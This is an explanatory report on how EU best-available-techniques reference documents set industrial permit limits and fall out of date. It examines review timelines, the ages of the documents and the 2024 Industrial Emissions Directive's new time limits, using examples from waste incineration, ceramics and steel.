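# How EU reference documents on best available techniques fall out of date, and what the 2024 Industrial Emissions Directive changes

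## How a reference document becomes a limit in a factory's permit

In the European Union, a large industrial plant needs a permit to operate, and the permit limits what the plant may release into air and water. National or regional authorities write these permits. For each industrial sector, the European Commission publishes a technical document on the best available techniques (BAT), meaning the most effective ways to prevent or reduce pollution that are economically and technically viable for the sector. One part of this document has legal force, and authorities must use it when they set a plant's emission limits.

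The governing law is the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive. It dates from 2010, and *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) amended it into its present form. This report calls them the 2010 directive and the 2024 directive. The law covers about 52,000 installations, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020). They include power plants, refineries, steelworks, cement kilns, paper mills and large pig and poultry farms, and together account for roughly a fifth of the EU's pollutant emissions to air by mass.

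Legislators wrote minimum limits into the directive itself for only a few sectors, including waste incineration. Limits in a statute go out of date, and the European Commission noted that those in older sector-by-sector directives could not keep pace with conclusions drawn from technical documents. The reference documents began as a way to fix outdated rules, but they now go out of date too, because revisions take years. Some documents still in force date from 2001 to 2009.

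Each word in "best available techniques" has a legal definition. *Techniques* covers the technology a plant uses and how people design, build, maintain, operate and dismantle the plant. To be *available*, a technique must exist on a scale that lets the sector adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. Operators must also have reasonable access to it, wherever it comes from. *Best* means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate.

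A process that runs only in a pilot plant does not count as "available", however clean it is. In practice the experts compare the good performers in a sector with the rest and generalise what the good performers do. This makes the resulting limits realistic, but it also means that a reference document reflects past practice to some degree even on the day it comes out.

### From shared data to a published range

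Burning waste produces nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The limit on these gases in an incinerator's permit starts with the best available techniques (BAT) reference document, or BREF, for waste incineration. The European Commission's list, *BAT reference documents*, includes more than thirty BREFs. Most cover a single sector, but a few "horizontal" ones cover matters common to several sectors, such as cooling systems or the storage of chemicals.

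A Commission office in Seville runs the work. It is called the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions, formerly the European IPPC Bureau, but most people in the field call it Seville. For each BREF, the bureau convenes a technical working group of experts from governments, industry, environmental groups and EU bodies, who negotiate the content. The European Chemicals Agency has also had a formal role in this exchange of information since the 2024 directive.

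The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* sets out the steps of a review. The bureau first collects "wishes" from the working group, meaning the changes members want and the information they want considered. A kick-off meeting then fixes the scope of the review and the data to gather. Members send in figures on emissions, consumption, techniques and costs, and can comment on one another's submissions through a shared online system. The bureau writes a draft, the members comment on it, and a final meeting settles which techniques count as BAT and which emission levels go with them.

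Much of the evidence comes from the companies that the limits will bind. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else has long runs of readings from inside the plants. Governments and environmental groups in the same working group can check the evidence, but only as far as their expertise and time allow.

Two other bodies act after the final meeting. The first is the forum required by Article 13 of the directive, which the Commission chairs and which includes member states, industry associations and environmental groups. Its members nominate the experts in the working groups, advise on the work programme, and give an opinion on each finished BREF. The opinion is public, and the Commission must take it into account. The second body is a committee made up only of member state representatives, which votes on the draft decision that turns the key chapter of the BREF into law.

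That chapter contains the BAT conclusions. The rest of a BREF describes how the sector works, what plants emit and which techniques the experts considered. Only the conclusions go through the vote and bind the authorities that write permits. For waste incineration, the forum gave its opinion on 27 February 2019. After a favourable committee opinion, the Commission adopted the conclusions on 12 November, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December.

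*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/2010* (2019) gives the ranges of nitrogen oxide emissions for incinerators that use best available techniques (BAT). The daily average is between 50 and 150 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas for an existing incinerator, and between 50 and 120 for a new one. Such a range is called a BAT-associated emission level (BAT-AEL), and it covers the emissions that plants achieve with BAT in normal operation.

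The decision sets a range rather than a single number because plants differ, and the same equipment performs differently in different places. It lists seven techniques for reducing nitrogen oxides, from better control of the fire to catalytic filter bags. Two of them use ammonia or a similar chemical, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides to form nitrogen and water. Selective catalytic reduction does this over a catalyst and can bring a plant's emissions down to the bottom of the range. Selective non-catalytic reduction does it in the hot gas without a catalyst. An old incinerator may have no room for a catalyst, and where catalytic reduction is not applicable, the top of the range for existing plants rises to 180 milligrams. Some of the ammonia escapes up the stack unreacted, so the decision also sets a range for ammonia, generally 2 to 10 milligrams.

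These concentrations mean little without the conditions attached to them. Laboratories express them for dry gas at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, with an oxygen content of 11 per cent. If the gas in the stack has a different oxygen content, the plant converts its reading with a standard formula:

E_R = E_M × (21 − O_R) / (21 − O_M)

Here E_M is the measured concentration, O_M the measured oxygen percentage, O_R the reference percentage of 11, and E_R the corrected result. The number 21 is the approximate percentage of oxygen in ordinary air. Suppose an incinerator's operator measures 120 milligrams in gas with 13 per cent oxygen. The correction multiplies the reading by 10/8, which gives 150, the top of the range for an existing plant. Without this step, an operator could meet any limit by blowing extra air into the stack.

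The list of techniques is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so an operator does not have to buy particular equipment. A plant may use another technique that protects the environment at least as well.

### From the range to one plant's permit

An operator must obey the emission limit value in its plant's permit. The authority must set this limit so that emissions in normal operation do not exceed the BAT-AEL. For nitrogen oxides from an existing incinerator, the limit can therefore be at most 150 milligrams, or 180 without catalytic reduction. The authority may set a lower limit, and the 2024 directive adds a duty to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve. The authority may set a higher one only through a formal derogation, where the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

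BREFs existed before the ceiling did, under the law that preceded the 2010 directive, but authorities had wide freedom to depart from them. The European Commission concluded that permits issued under that law often ignored the BAT described in the BREFs and set limits that were often too lax.

Under Article 21(3), within four years of the publication of BAT conclusions for a plant's main activity, the authority must reconsider all the conditions in the permit, update them where necessary, and make sure that the plant complies. The four years cover both the paperwork and any building work. Existing waste incineration plants had until 3 December 2023, while any plant with a first permit after 3 December 2019 had to comply immediately, according to the *Waste Incineration BATC 2019 briefing* (2019) from the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups.

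For example, Dublin Waste to Energy, which operates a large incinerator on Dublin's Poolbeg peninsula, applied in June 2019 to burn 690,000 tonnes of waste a year instead of 600,000. The new conclusions came out while the application was pending, so the review had to cover both the proposed increase and the conclusions. The company compared its operations with the new BREF and committed to meeting the conclusions by November 2023, close to the Article 21 deadline.

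The Irish Environmental Protection Agency then made its own check. Cope (2023), in *Inspector's Report on an Industrial Emissions Licence Review*, found that the plant's techniques, together with the conditions and limits in the draft licence, satisfied the applicable conclusions. The operator wanted to burn several kinds of sludge, but its assessment left out the separate energy-efficiency levels that the 2019 decision sets for them, and the application gave no details of how the plant would handle the material. Cope kept the sludges out of the draft licence, including some that the previous licence had allowed.

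The Environmental Protection Agency granted the *Industrial Emissions Licence* (2023) on 16 October 2023, about seven weeks before the deadline. The licence defines BAT by reference to the 2019 decision, and its schedule of emission limits turns the ranges into figures for this plant. The Dublin review began with a request for more capacity, but new conclusions alone can also prompt a change. In another case, the agency amended an incineration licence expressly to bring it into line with the 2019 decision, and kept or tightened each emission limit.

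Where a limit falls in the range affects how much a plant may emit. The Dublin incinerator runs day and night all year, and Cope gives the flow from its stacks as 275,000 cubic metres an hour. If that volume refers to gas at the standard conditions, a limit of 50 milligrams per cubic metre would allow about 14 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and a limit of 150 milligrams would allow about 41.

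### Why the age of a document matters

BAT conclusions have no expiry date. They remain the legal reference for permits until the Commission publishes new ones, however much technology has changed. Suppose that cheaper and smaller catalysts allowed every existing incinerator in Europe to reach 80 milligrams. The ceiling would still be 150 while the Seville bureau and the working group reviewed the BREF, the forum gave its opinion and the committee voted. After the new conclusions were published, existing plants would have up to four more years to comply.

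Some of the oldest BREFs predate the 2010 directive and have never gone through the committee vote that turns conclusions into a binding decision. Under Article 13(7), their conclusions remain a reference for permits but do not set a ceiling on emission limits. The ceramics industry, for example, still has a BREF from August 2007. An authority that licenses a ceramics plant must consult it, but it does not cap the plant's emissions as the 2019 decision does for an incinerator.

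Old documents also apply to plants whose main BREF is fairly new. In its notice on the Dublin licence, the Environmental Protection Agency listed BREFs on industrial cooling from December 2001, on storage from July 2006 and on energy efficiency from February 2009. Updating one of these would not by itself start the four-year period for an incinerator, because that period depends on conclusions for the plant's main activity. The authority would take the new text into account the next time it reconsidered the permit.

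Authorities can work around an outdated document. They must follow developments in BAT, and they may set stricter conditions than the conclusions support. They must revisit a permit if the plant's pollution is serious enough to call for new limits, or if the area would otherwise miss a legal standard for air or water quality. But these powers depend on local conditions or on one authority's willingness to act before others, which imposes costs on its own plants that competitors elsewhere avoid. Only the publication of new conclusions affects a whole sector at once.

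For plants that already held a permit before 1 July 2026, several of the 2024 directive's new duties begin only when the authority updates the permit, often because new BAT conclusions have come out. The latest possible start date is 1 September 2036. A slow review therefore delays these duties as well as the use of new technology.

People who write AI law face a similar problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", a phrase whose meaning is no more fixed than that of "best available". Somebody has to decide which methods currently qualify, on whose evidence, and when older ones stop being good enough. The EU has used reference documents to settle such questions for industrial pollution since at least 2001, and the 2010 directive added the committee vote and the four-year deadline for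 permits. There is now enough experience with this procedure to see where it falls behind.

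## How long a review takes and how old the documents have become

The guidance on reviews that the European Commission adopted in 2012 allows 24 to 39 months for the technical work on a revised BREF, from the call for wishes to the final draft. In practice, reviews take longer. The reviews for ceramics and for the surface treatment of metals and plastics reached their final meetings in 2026, and each had by then taken at least twice as long since its kick-off as the guidance allows.

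Under the guidance, members of the technical working group get two months to send in their wishes, and the Seville bureau gets three more to sort them and hold the kick-off meeting. Data collection then takes six months. The bureau has four to six months to write a first draft, and the members have two or three months to comment on it. The final meeting comes three to five months after that, and the final draft four months later. New documents and difficult reviews may need a second draft with its own round of comments, which adds five to ten months.

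After that point, the guidance sets almost no time limits. The forum must receive the final draft at least eight weeks before it meets, but there is no deadline for the vote or for publication. For waste incineration, going from the forum's opinion to publication took a little over nine months in 2019. If that is typical, a review that went exactly to plan would produce binding conclusions about three years after the call for wishes, or up to about four with a second draft.

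The surface treatment review, which covers processes such as electroplating, has left enough dates for a comparison with the plan.

| Stage | Plan (months) | Surface treatment review (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Call for wishes | 2 | 2 |
| Preparing and holding the kick-off meeting | 3 | 4 |
| Collecting data and writing the first draft | 10–12 | 32 |
| Comments on the draft | 2–3 | 3 |
| Preparing and holding the final meeting | 3–5 | 17 |
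| Total to the final meeting, with one draft | 20–25 | 58 |

The European IPPC Bureau, now called EU-BRITE for short, opened the call for wishes on 17 November 2021 in its *Guidelines for the expression of initial positions* (2021), with a deadline of 21 January 2022. It held the kick-off meeting online from 30 May to 7 June 2022 (EU-BRITE, 2022). The first draft came out on 12 February 2025, and EU-BRITE (2025) gave members until 9 May to comment. According to EU-BRITE, 92 people took part in the final meeting, from 28 September to 2 October 2026.

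The working group's members sent in their wishes and comments roughly on schedule. Nearly all of the overrun came in the two stretches when the bureau and the working group were gathering, interpreting and debating plant data. In March 2026, ten months after the comment period closed, they held what EU-BRITE (2026) described as a second data assessment workshop, where they were still discussing emissions to water and air and the use of energy and water.

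The ceramics review took longer still. The report of its kick-off meeting dates from February 2021, and the final meeting took place from 2 to 6 February 2026, according to EU-BRITE (2026). That is about 60 months, while the plan allows 15 to 20 between the two meetings, or 20 to 30 with a second draft. Both reviews began under the 2010 directive and reached their final meetings under the 2024 one, so the change of law may explain part of the delay.

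Long reviews are not new. A chart from around 2011 by LAI, a joint working group of Germany's federal and state authorities on pollution control, gives five years or slightly more for the first revisions of the documents on steel, cement and glass, and more than six for non-ferrous metals. Several of the reviews on the chart were far from finished. Its timeline stops at 2013, but the conclusions for non-ferrous metals came out in June 2016 and those for pig and poultry farms in February 2017. Some later reviews were faster. *Support to the evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive* (Grebot, Tweed and colleagues, 2020), a consultants' study for the Commission, gives a range from just over three years for wood-based panels to more than five for large combustion plants.

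### The age of the documents

The preamble to the 2010 directive sets out an aim, repeated in the 2012 guidance, that the Commission should update each BREF within eight years of the previous version. The 2024 directive keeps the eight-year period and adds a four-year limit for the review itself. Of the 34 existing documents on the European Commission's list, 25 are more than eight years old in December 2026, and 18 are more than twelve years old.

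| Document | Published | Age in December 2026 (full years) | Caps emission limits in permits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial cooling systems | December 2001 | 25 | No |
| Emissions from storage | July 2006 | 20 | No |
| Surface treatment of metals and plastics | August 2006 | 20 | No |
| Ceramics | August 2007 | 19 | No |
| Polymers | August 2007 | 19 | No |
| Energy efficiency | February 2009 | 17 | No |
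| Iron and steel | March 2012 | 14 | Yes |
| Glass | March 2012 | 14 | Yes |
| Cement, lime and magnesium oxide | April 2013 | 13 | Yes |
| Waste incineration | December 2019 | 7 | Yes |
| Smitheries and foundries | November 2024 | 2 | Yes |

Eleven documents date from before the 2010 directive, and the list shows only two of them, ceramics and surface treatment, under review. Most of the others are this old because nobody had started reviewing them, rather than because a review was slow. Grebot and colleagues reproduce the provisional agenda for a 2020 workshop on what to review next. It lists five chemical BREFs, including the one on polymers, as documents "that will not be reviewed", and leaves open what will happen to them. It also includes a discussion of whether to review the documents on cooling, energy efficiency and economics at all. The review of the storage document had no date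 yet. Since then the bureau has begun a new document on bulk inorganic chemicals, which will presumably replace two of the five, but the polymers BREF that plastics manufacturers have in 2026 still dates from 2007.

Some documents also rest on older evidence than their publication dates suggest. The conclusions for large combustion plants date from December 2021, but they replaced a 2017 version that an EU court had annulled. The European Commission had one year to adopt the replacement, far too little time to collect new data. The steel conclusions came out in March 2012, but the Commission acknowledged in its 2020 evaluation that most of the work on them was done before legislators adopted the 2010 directive.

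### How long one set of data can stay in use

A plant's emission limit can be based on data collected long before the BREF was published. Suppose a review starts with a kick-off meeting in year 0, operators send in their plant data in year 1, and the Commission publishes the BAT conclusions in year 5. An existing plant then has up to four years to comply, so its permit and equipment may not match the conclusions until year 9. In 2020, the European Commission described a similar time lag of almost ten years between the start of a review and the application of its results.

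If the Commission publishes the next conclusions exactly eight years later, in year 13, and the plant again takes the full four years, the old limits apply until year 17. By then the data behind them are 16 years old, though the plant's permit may not have included the limits until year 9.

Three periods make up the total:

age of the data at the end = (data to publication) + (publication to next publication) + (publication to permit) = 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 years

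The example assumes that the authority uses all the time it has and never tightens the permit on its own initiative. It also assumes a five-year review, slightly shorter than the one for ceramics, and an eight-year interval, which the Commission has exceeded for most of its documents. The interval has the largest effect on the total. A review that took three years instead of five would cut the total from 16 years to 14, while an interval of 14 years, the present age of the glass conclusions, would raise it to 22.

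Steel will probably do worse than that. EU-BRITE (2026) announced the start of the steel review on 6 March 2026, and the survey form that the environmental federation EEB (2026) filled in dates the revision to 2026–2030. If the new conclusions come out in 2030 and the last permits follow in 2034, some steelworks will have limits based largely on data from 2010 or earlier until 2034.

The cut-off for data adds to the problem. After the six months for data collection, the working group accepts new information only in exceptional circumstances, and the bureau uses it only if it makes a substantial difference to the conclusions. The rule is sensible, because a draft cannot be finished while the evidence keeps changing. But a technique first shown to work in the second year of a five-year review will usually be left out of that review. In the example above, it would first appear in conclusions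 in year 13, and some plants would not have to match it until year 17.

### Why the reviews form a queue

The bureau and the working groups handle six to eight reviews at a time, according to the European Commission's evaluation. That number largely determines how often each document can be reviewed.

The Commission's list has 38 rows, four of which are documents that the bureau is drawing up for the first time. That leaves 34 existing documents, or 32 without the two on methods (economics and monitoring), so 33 is a fair working figure. At four years each, 33 reviews take 132 years of work. With eight reviews running at once, a full round takes 16 and a half years, and with six it takes 22. To finish a round in eight years, the bureau would have to run 16 or 17 reviews at once, at least twice as many as it does now. If all four new documents add to the total, a round with six to eight reviews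 at once takes between 18 and 25 years.

If six to eight reviews run in parallel and each takes four years, 1.5 to 2 will finish each year. This rough model fits the record, since between March 2012 and November 2024 the Commission published the BAT conclusions now in force for 22 documents, or about 1.7 a year. Reviewing every document once every eight years would require finishing more than four a year.

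Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The Commission puts the cost of developing a BREF at 5 to 10 million euros. Grebot and colleagues estimated 3.6 million euros for a small sector, 20.7 million for a large and varied one, and 7.9 million on average. Their figures are approximate because they had to assume the hours worked and the hourly costs. At their average, running 16 or 17 reviews in parallel would cost participants about 32 million euros a year in total, compared with 12 to 16 million for six to eight. The Commission valued the health and environmental benefits of the 2012 steel conclusions alone at 932 million euros a year. A revision may well bring less than the first binding conclusions did, and most of the steel industry declined to help with that assessment, but the estimated benefits are still far larger than the costs of the reviews.

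People are harder to find. The bureau accounts for only about 1.4 million of the 7.9 million euros, compared with 2.1 million for industry representatives and 1.5 million for national authorities. Another 2.1 million goes on "shadow groups", whose members feed information into a review without sitting in the working group. Hiring more staff in Seville would therefore not be enough, because every extra review also needs officials, plant engineers and campaigners who know the sector. Environmental groups are probably stretched the most. Their share of the average cost is about 76,000 euros, or 1 per cent, and zero in the low-cost estimate. If the number of reviews doubled and only their budget stayed the same, industry's figures would get even less scrutiny than they do now.

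### Why a single review takes so long

A typical review draws on 300 to 800 questionnaires, each covering one plant. The bureau plots the readings for each pollutant from lowest to highest and marks which technique each plant uses. The working group then looks for a range that good plants achieve. For suspended solids in waste water from chemical plants, it settled on 5 to 35 milligrams per litre, which included about 52 of roughly 72 data points.

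The group has to repeat this for every pollutant, and the amount of work varies widely between sectors. The conclusions for wood-based panels contain 19 emission ranges, 16 to air and 3 to water. Those for large combustion plants contain 282, plus 81 levels for energy performance. This probably largely explains why the review for wood-based panels took a little over three years and the one for large combustion plants took more than five.

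The data also have gaps, because the law the Commission evaluated in 2020 did not oblige companies to supply data. Plants usually have good records for pollutants that their permits already limit. For pollutants that have only recently caused concern, such as microplastics in water, there may be hardly any readings. Without readings the working group cannot derive a range, so even a new BREF can be out of date on these pollutants. Several people the Commission consulted thought that reviews tend to return to the same substances for this reason.

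Information on costs is even scarcer. Companies often treat it as confidential, and the Commission found that industry had generally not provided much of it. When Grebot and colleagues asked whether reviews took enough account of costs, 99 of 175 industry respondents answered "rarely" or "never", though industry could have fixed part of this problem by providing more cost data. Companies also complained, with more reason, that the questionnaires were too long, and others doubted that member states were consistent in choosing which plants received them.

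The working group, which can have from about 60 to more than 250 members, then tries to reach consensus at a final meeting. A member that cannot accept a conclusion may have its dissent recorded in the BREF as a "split view", and it can raise the matter again in the forum. In five earlier reviews, national representatives and industry associations each made up about 40 per cent of the group. One Belgian authority complained that industry sometimes sent so many people that their numbers alone made an option seem to have majority support.

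The participants have worked on these problems for years. A workshop in Berlin in 2014 took stock of the improvements, which include collecting information before a review formally starts, concentrating on a few key environmental issues and holding some meetings online. The Commission concluded in 2020 that the process had become more efficient. This is hard to see in the dates, since the later reviews of ceramics and surface treatment both took more than four years from kick-off to final meeting, though they might have taken longer without the improvements.

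In most groups of respondents to the evaluation's survey, just over half found the length of the reviews about right. Among the rest, national authorities and environmental groups tended to find it too long, while industry tended to find it too short. Companies have an interest in delay because new limits cost them money, but they also fill in the questionnaires for the reviews, and a shorter review would give them less time to do it.

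### What the evaluation found on innovation

The European Commission concluded that the 2010 directive had stimulated innovation only to a limited degree. It wrote that BAT are "inherently 'backward looking'" and that even a very fast review would not change this, though it would shorten the time between a technique becoming commercially available and appearing in BAT conclusions.

BREFs have a chapter on emerging techniques, which are not yet commercial but could offer better environmental protection or lower costs. According to the evaluation, working groups paid it little attention because nothing in it affected the binding conclusions, and authorities rarely used it when they wrote permits. The working groups also included few of the people with the most to contribute. Grebot and colleagues cite an earlier study of five reviews, in which companies that develop new techniques made up about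 4 per cent of the working groups and organisations that help bring research into commercial use did not take part.

Before the evaluation was published, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such documents, asked for a discussion of whether the long revision process could keep up with fast and continuous innovation. The Commission responded by adding a section on innovation that describes how the system is supposed to work: companies keep improving their techniques between reviews, the best performers set the standard for the next one, and the resulting limits create a larger market for the equipment. The section does not measure how far the documents lag behind the technology, so the board's question remained largely unanswered.

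The mechanism works to some extent, since some techniques that one BREF listed as emerging became BAT in the next. But a company that invents a better filter must first sell it to plants that have no obligation to buy it, then wait for reviewers to notice those plants, and then wait for authorities to update permits. If reviews are 15 years or more apart, an investor may reasonably ignore the prospect of a regulated market.

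There is little direct evidence that technology has overtaken a BREF. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/75/EU on Industrial Emissions* (2021) counted 22 cases in which authorities had set limits stricter than the range in the BAT conclusions. These were most common in the glass industry, and the Commission suggested that techniques might have advanced since the glass conclusions of 2012. That is plausible, but 22 cases among some 52,000 installations are very few. The glass conclusions also led to more exemptions for individual plants than any others, so some glassworks found the same ranges too hard to meet. Authorities seldom go beyond the conclusions, so the rarity of stricter permits is weak evidence of what plants could achieve.

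The steel conclusions may be a better example of the problems old data cause. An assessment made after they took effect found that only about 20 per cent of processes in the sector had to change anything. By comparison, about 72 per cent of large coal-fired and other solid-fuel plants were forecast to need new or additional equipment. The steel industry may already have been clean, or the levels may have been too lax from the start. The Commission leaned towards the second explanation, noting that most of the work on steel predated the stricter guidance of 2012, but it admitted that the industry's refusal to cooperate made the result uncertain.

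### What the time buys

The main advantage of the slow process is the data it collects. A BAT-AEL describes what identifiable plants have achieved with known equipment, under what operating conditions, and how they measured the result. When an operator objects that nobody can meet a limit, the authority can point to plants that do. A panel of experts could choose a stricter limit much faster, but it would not have this evidence to support it.

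A long review also helps countries agree. Every committee vote on BAT conclusions up to 2020 had gone in favour, some of them unanimously. Authorities also seem to apply the conclusions with fairly few exemptions. For steel and glass together, authorities in 15 countries granted exemptions to 82 of about 780 installations, just over 10 per cent, often from only one conclusion. Countries that have argued over a number for several years, and seen the data behind it, have less reason to resist it afterwards. One could object that limits almost everyone accepts are probably not very demanding, and the steel figures partly support that objection.

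Companies also gain legal certainty. Equipment to clean flue gas is expensive and lasts for many years, so operators want to know that the limit they bought it to meet will not change soon after installation. Operators of large combustion plants complained that they had to comply with one set of requirements in 2016 and another in 2021, and some studies warned that plants might have to close before their owners had recovered the investment. Careful procedure also matters for legal certainty. When the EU's General Court annulled the 2017 conclusions for these plants in January 2021, they stayed in force until they were replaced, so permits kept their legal basis. But the Commission had to adopt the decision again for the sector that causes the most air pollution damage under the directive.

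Some parts of the delay contribute more to these benefits than others. Plant data take time to collect and analyse, and operators need time to rebuild. The forum's opinion, the vote and publication, which give the conclusions their legitimacy and legal force, took less than a year for waste incineration. Waiting ten years to start the next review adds neither data nor agreement. It gives operators far more stability than an eight-year cycle would, but it leaves in place limits that no longer reflect what good plants can do.

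## The new time limits on reviews and whether they can be met

The 2024 directive sets a firm limit on how long a review may last, but only an aim for how often reviews should happen. A firm limit on frequency and an aim for duration would probably keep documents more current, because long gaps between reviews add more to a document's age than slow reviews do. The reviews under way in 2026 suggest that even the existing firm limit will be hard to meet.

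### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 governs the exchange of information that produces each BREF. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changed the rules as follows.

| Step | Before the reform | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between versions | Aim of eight years, in the preamble and the guidance | Aim of eight years, in Article 13 itself |
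| Order of reviews | Forum advises on the work programme | Documents with the greatest potential to improve protection of health or the environment come first |
| Length of one review | 24 to 39 months for the technical work, in the guidance | Four years at most for the exchange of information |
| Forum's opinion | No deadline | Within six months of the final meeting |
| Committee vote and adoption | No deadline | No deadline |

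Under Article 13, the exchange of information "shall aim at" an eight-year cycle. The Commission must work towards this target but does not break the law merely by missing it. The limits of four years and six months are mandatory. The rule on priorities is also mandatory, but it leaves so much to judgement that a breach would be hard to prove.

The new four-year limit gives the Seville bureau and the working groups more time than the 2012 guidance formally allowed, but they must now meet it. They seldom kept to the earlier timetable.

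Article 13 sets no penalty for missing any of these time limits. If a review runs late, the old conclusions stay in force and plants keep their existing permit limits. The EU treaties allow a member state or the European Parliament to sue the Commission for failing to act, but a successful case would only oblige the Commission to finish the review and would not itself tighten any permits.

Reviewing some sectors first makes sense for a bureau that can handle only six to eight reviews at a time, but the priority rule doesn't reduce the backlog. Because the eight-year cycle is only an aim, a document with little potential to improve protection can wait indefinitely.

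### The rewritten guidance

The 2024 directive also told the Commission to amend the 2012 guidance on reviews by 1 July 2026. The Commission missed that date, as the committee of member state representatives approved a draft only on 13 July, EU-BRITE reported. The committee also approved operating rules for large pig and poultry farms that day. The Commission adopted the farm rules on 8 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032* (2026).

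The guidance seems to have taken longer. Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian website that tracks EU law, still listed it as a draft in mid-November. Until the Commission adopts the new version, the 2012 guidance remains in force, even for the steel and battery reviews that began in 2026.

The main new tool is the partial review. If catalysts for waste incinerators became much cheaper, for example, a partial review could revise the range for nitrogen oxides and leave the ranges for dust and mercury alone. The working group would then need data on one or two pollutants instead of all of them, which should shorten data collection, the slowest part of a review.

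It is not yet clear how a partial review would affect permits. If every partial review started the four-year period for updating permits, operators could face several permit changes in quick succession. If it did not, the new range might not apply to most plants until after the next full review, which could be years away. It is also unclear whether revising one part of a document would restart the eight-year period for the rest.

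The draft guidance changes the steps of a review and repeats both time limits. The Norwegian government describes the eight-year limit as a requirement, but Article 13 calls it an "aim". If the guidance and the directive differ, the directive prevails, since the guidance only implements it.

Other changes add work to the reviews, which must now pay more attention to resource efficiency, waste, hazardous substances, greenhouse gases, biodiversity and critical raw materials. Where the data are good enough, the conclusions must also include binding levels for environmental performance, such as water use. The Norwegian government expects stricter and more extensive permits as a result. Each new level needs its own data, and working groups already struggle to collect enough data on emissions.

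Some of the new participants could reduce the work of a review. The European Chemicals Agency knows which hazardous substances an industry is likely to use, and the innovation centre INCITE will assess new techniques before a working group has to. The European Environment Agency will also take part. How much time this saves depends on whether their information arrives before the working group starts collecting its own.

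The directive also changes who may see the data. Companies' confidential information now normally goes only to the Commission and to public officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else gets an anonymised version. Environmental and industry representatives can see the original only if the information exchange would not work otherwise, and only after signing a similar agreement. Companies may become more willing to share cost figures, which past reviews badly lacked. But someone has to anonymise the material and settle disputes over what is confidential, and environmental groups will find it harder to check a figure if they do not know which plant it came from.

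### When the four years begin

Article 13 does not define when an exchange of information begins or ends, and the Norwegian summary of the new guidance gives no starting point either. The period could start with the call for wishes or the kick-off meeting, and end with the final meeting, the final draft or the forum's opinion.

The choice of start and end points can move the deadline by a year or more. In the surface treatment review, the kick-off meeting came six months after the call for wishes, and the forum now has up to six months after the final meeting to give its opinion. The limit is 48 months. The review took 52 months on the shortest count, from kick-off to final meeting, and will have taken 64 on the longest, from the call for wishes to the last day for the forum's opinion.

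The ceramics review took about 60 months from its first meeting to its final one. Neither it nor the surface treatment review necessarily broke the law, because both began before the limit existed and Article 13 has no special rule for reviews already under way. If their time is counted from 4 August 2024, when the directive entered into force, the ceramics review took 18 months to reach its final meeting and the surface treatment review took 26. Both reviews show that the bureau and the working groups will have to move faster than they recently have to meet the limit.

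A late starting point would also make the limit easier to get around. Before the kick-off meeting on battery factories, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, EU-BRITE asked the working group to send initial information by 24 March. The bureau calls this frontloading, and it is a sensible way to prepare. But if the four years begin only at kick-off, the bureau could meet the limit by doing more of the work before that meeting, without publishing anything sooner.

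### What the limits mean for ceramics, surface treatment and steel

In December 2026 the three reviews were at different stages. More than 130 experts took part in the final meeting on ceramics in February, and EU-BRITE described it as finalising the first BAT conclusions under the new directive. The forum's opinion was due by 6 August. In December the Commission's list still showed the 2007 document, so the new conclusions had not been published. The forum has until 2 April 2027 to give its opinion on surface treatment. The steel review had begun only in March.

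The table below estimates when each review will affect permits. It assumes that the forum uses its full six months, that the vote and publication take nine months, roughly as long as for waste incineration, and that authorities use all four years to update permits. The steel review has three rows because its pace is still unknown.

| Review | Final meeting | Forum's opinion | Publication | Last permits |
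|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | February 2026 | August 2026 | May 2027 | May 2031 |
| Surface treatment | October 2026 | April 2027 | January 2028 | January 2032 |
| Steel, if the four years include the forum's opinion | September 2029 | March 2030 | December 2030 | December 2034 |
| Steel, if the four years end at the final meeting | March 2030 | September 2030 | June 2031 | June 2035 |
| Steel, at the pace of surface treatment | January 2031 | July 2031 | April 2032 | April 2036 |

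Publication in 2030 and permits in 2034 are therefore possible for steel only on the strictest reading of the limit. The working group would have to reach its final meeting within 42 months of restarting. The surface treatment review took 58 months from its call for wishes, so the steel review would have to cover more subjects in over a quarter less time.

A steelmaking review could be finished within the time limit, since the much smaller review for wood-based panels took just over three years. But steelmaking involves many separate processes, from coke ovens to blast furnaces, and the industry has less reason to hurry than the regulators do.

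A hard limit could also affect quality. When time runs short, a working group can most easily drop a pollutant with poor data, often one that has only recently caused concern. It could also settle on a wide range that nobody objects to. Either choice would let the Commission publish on time but leave part of the document out of date from the start.

The new conclusions will matter a good deal to the ceramics industry, even though they are late, because they will contain its first binding ranges.

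### The transitional calendar and its end date

Existing plants follow the old rules until new BAT conclusions or a permit update, and until 1 September 2036 at the latest. According to the directive's preamble, this gives existing activities about twelve years from the directive's entry into force. Activities that the directive covers for the first time get about ten years.

The preamble links these periods to the number of BREFs that need a review. Twelve years equals one eight-year review cycle plus the four years authorities have to update permits. If the Commission reviewed every document once by August 2032, all existing plants could switch to the new rules through an ordinary permit update, and hardly any would need to rely on the final date. Legislators wrote that they expected new conclusions to take effect earlier for most activities.

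That now looks unlikely. To give plants the full four years before the final date, the Commission would have to publish conclusions by September 2032. At the past rate of 1.5 to 2 documents a year, it would publish about 9 to 12 between December 2026 and that date. This is well under half of the 34 existing documents, even after excluding those on methods and on matters common to several sectors, such as cooling. Some plants in the remaining sectors will switch before 2036 because their authority updates the permit for another reason, but many others will probably wait until then.

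On that date the new duties will apply to them, but their BAT conclusions may still be out of date. An authority would then have to look for the strictest limit a plant can achieve within a range based on data from before 2012. It could not set binding levels for water use if the conclusions contained none.

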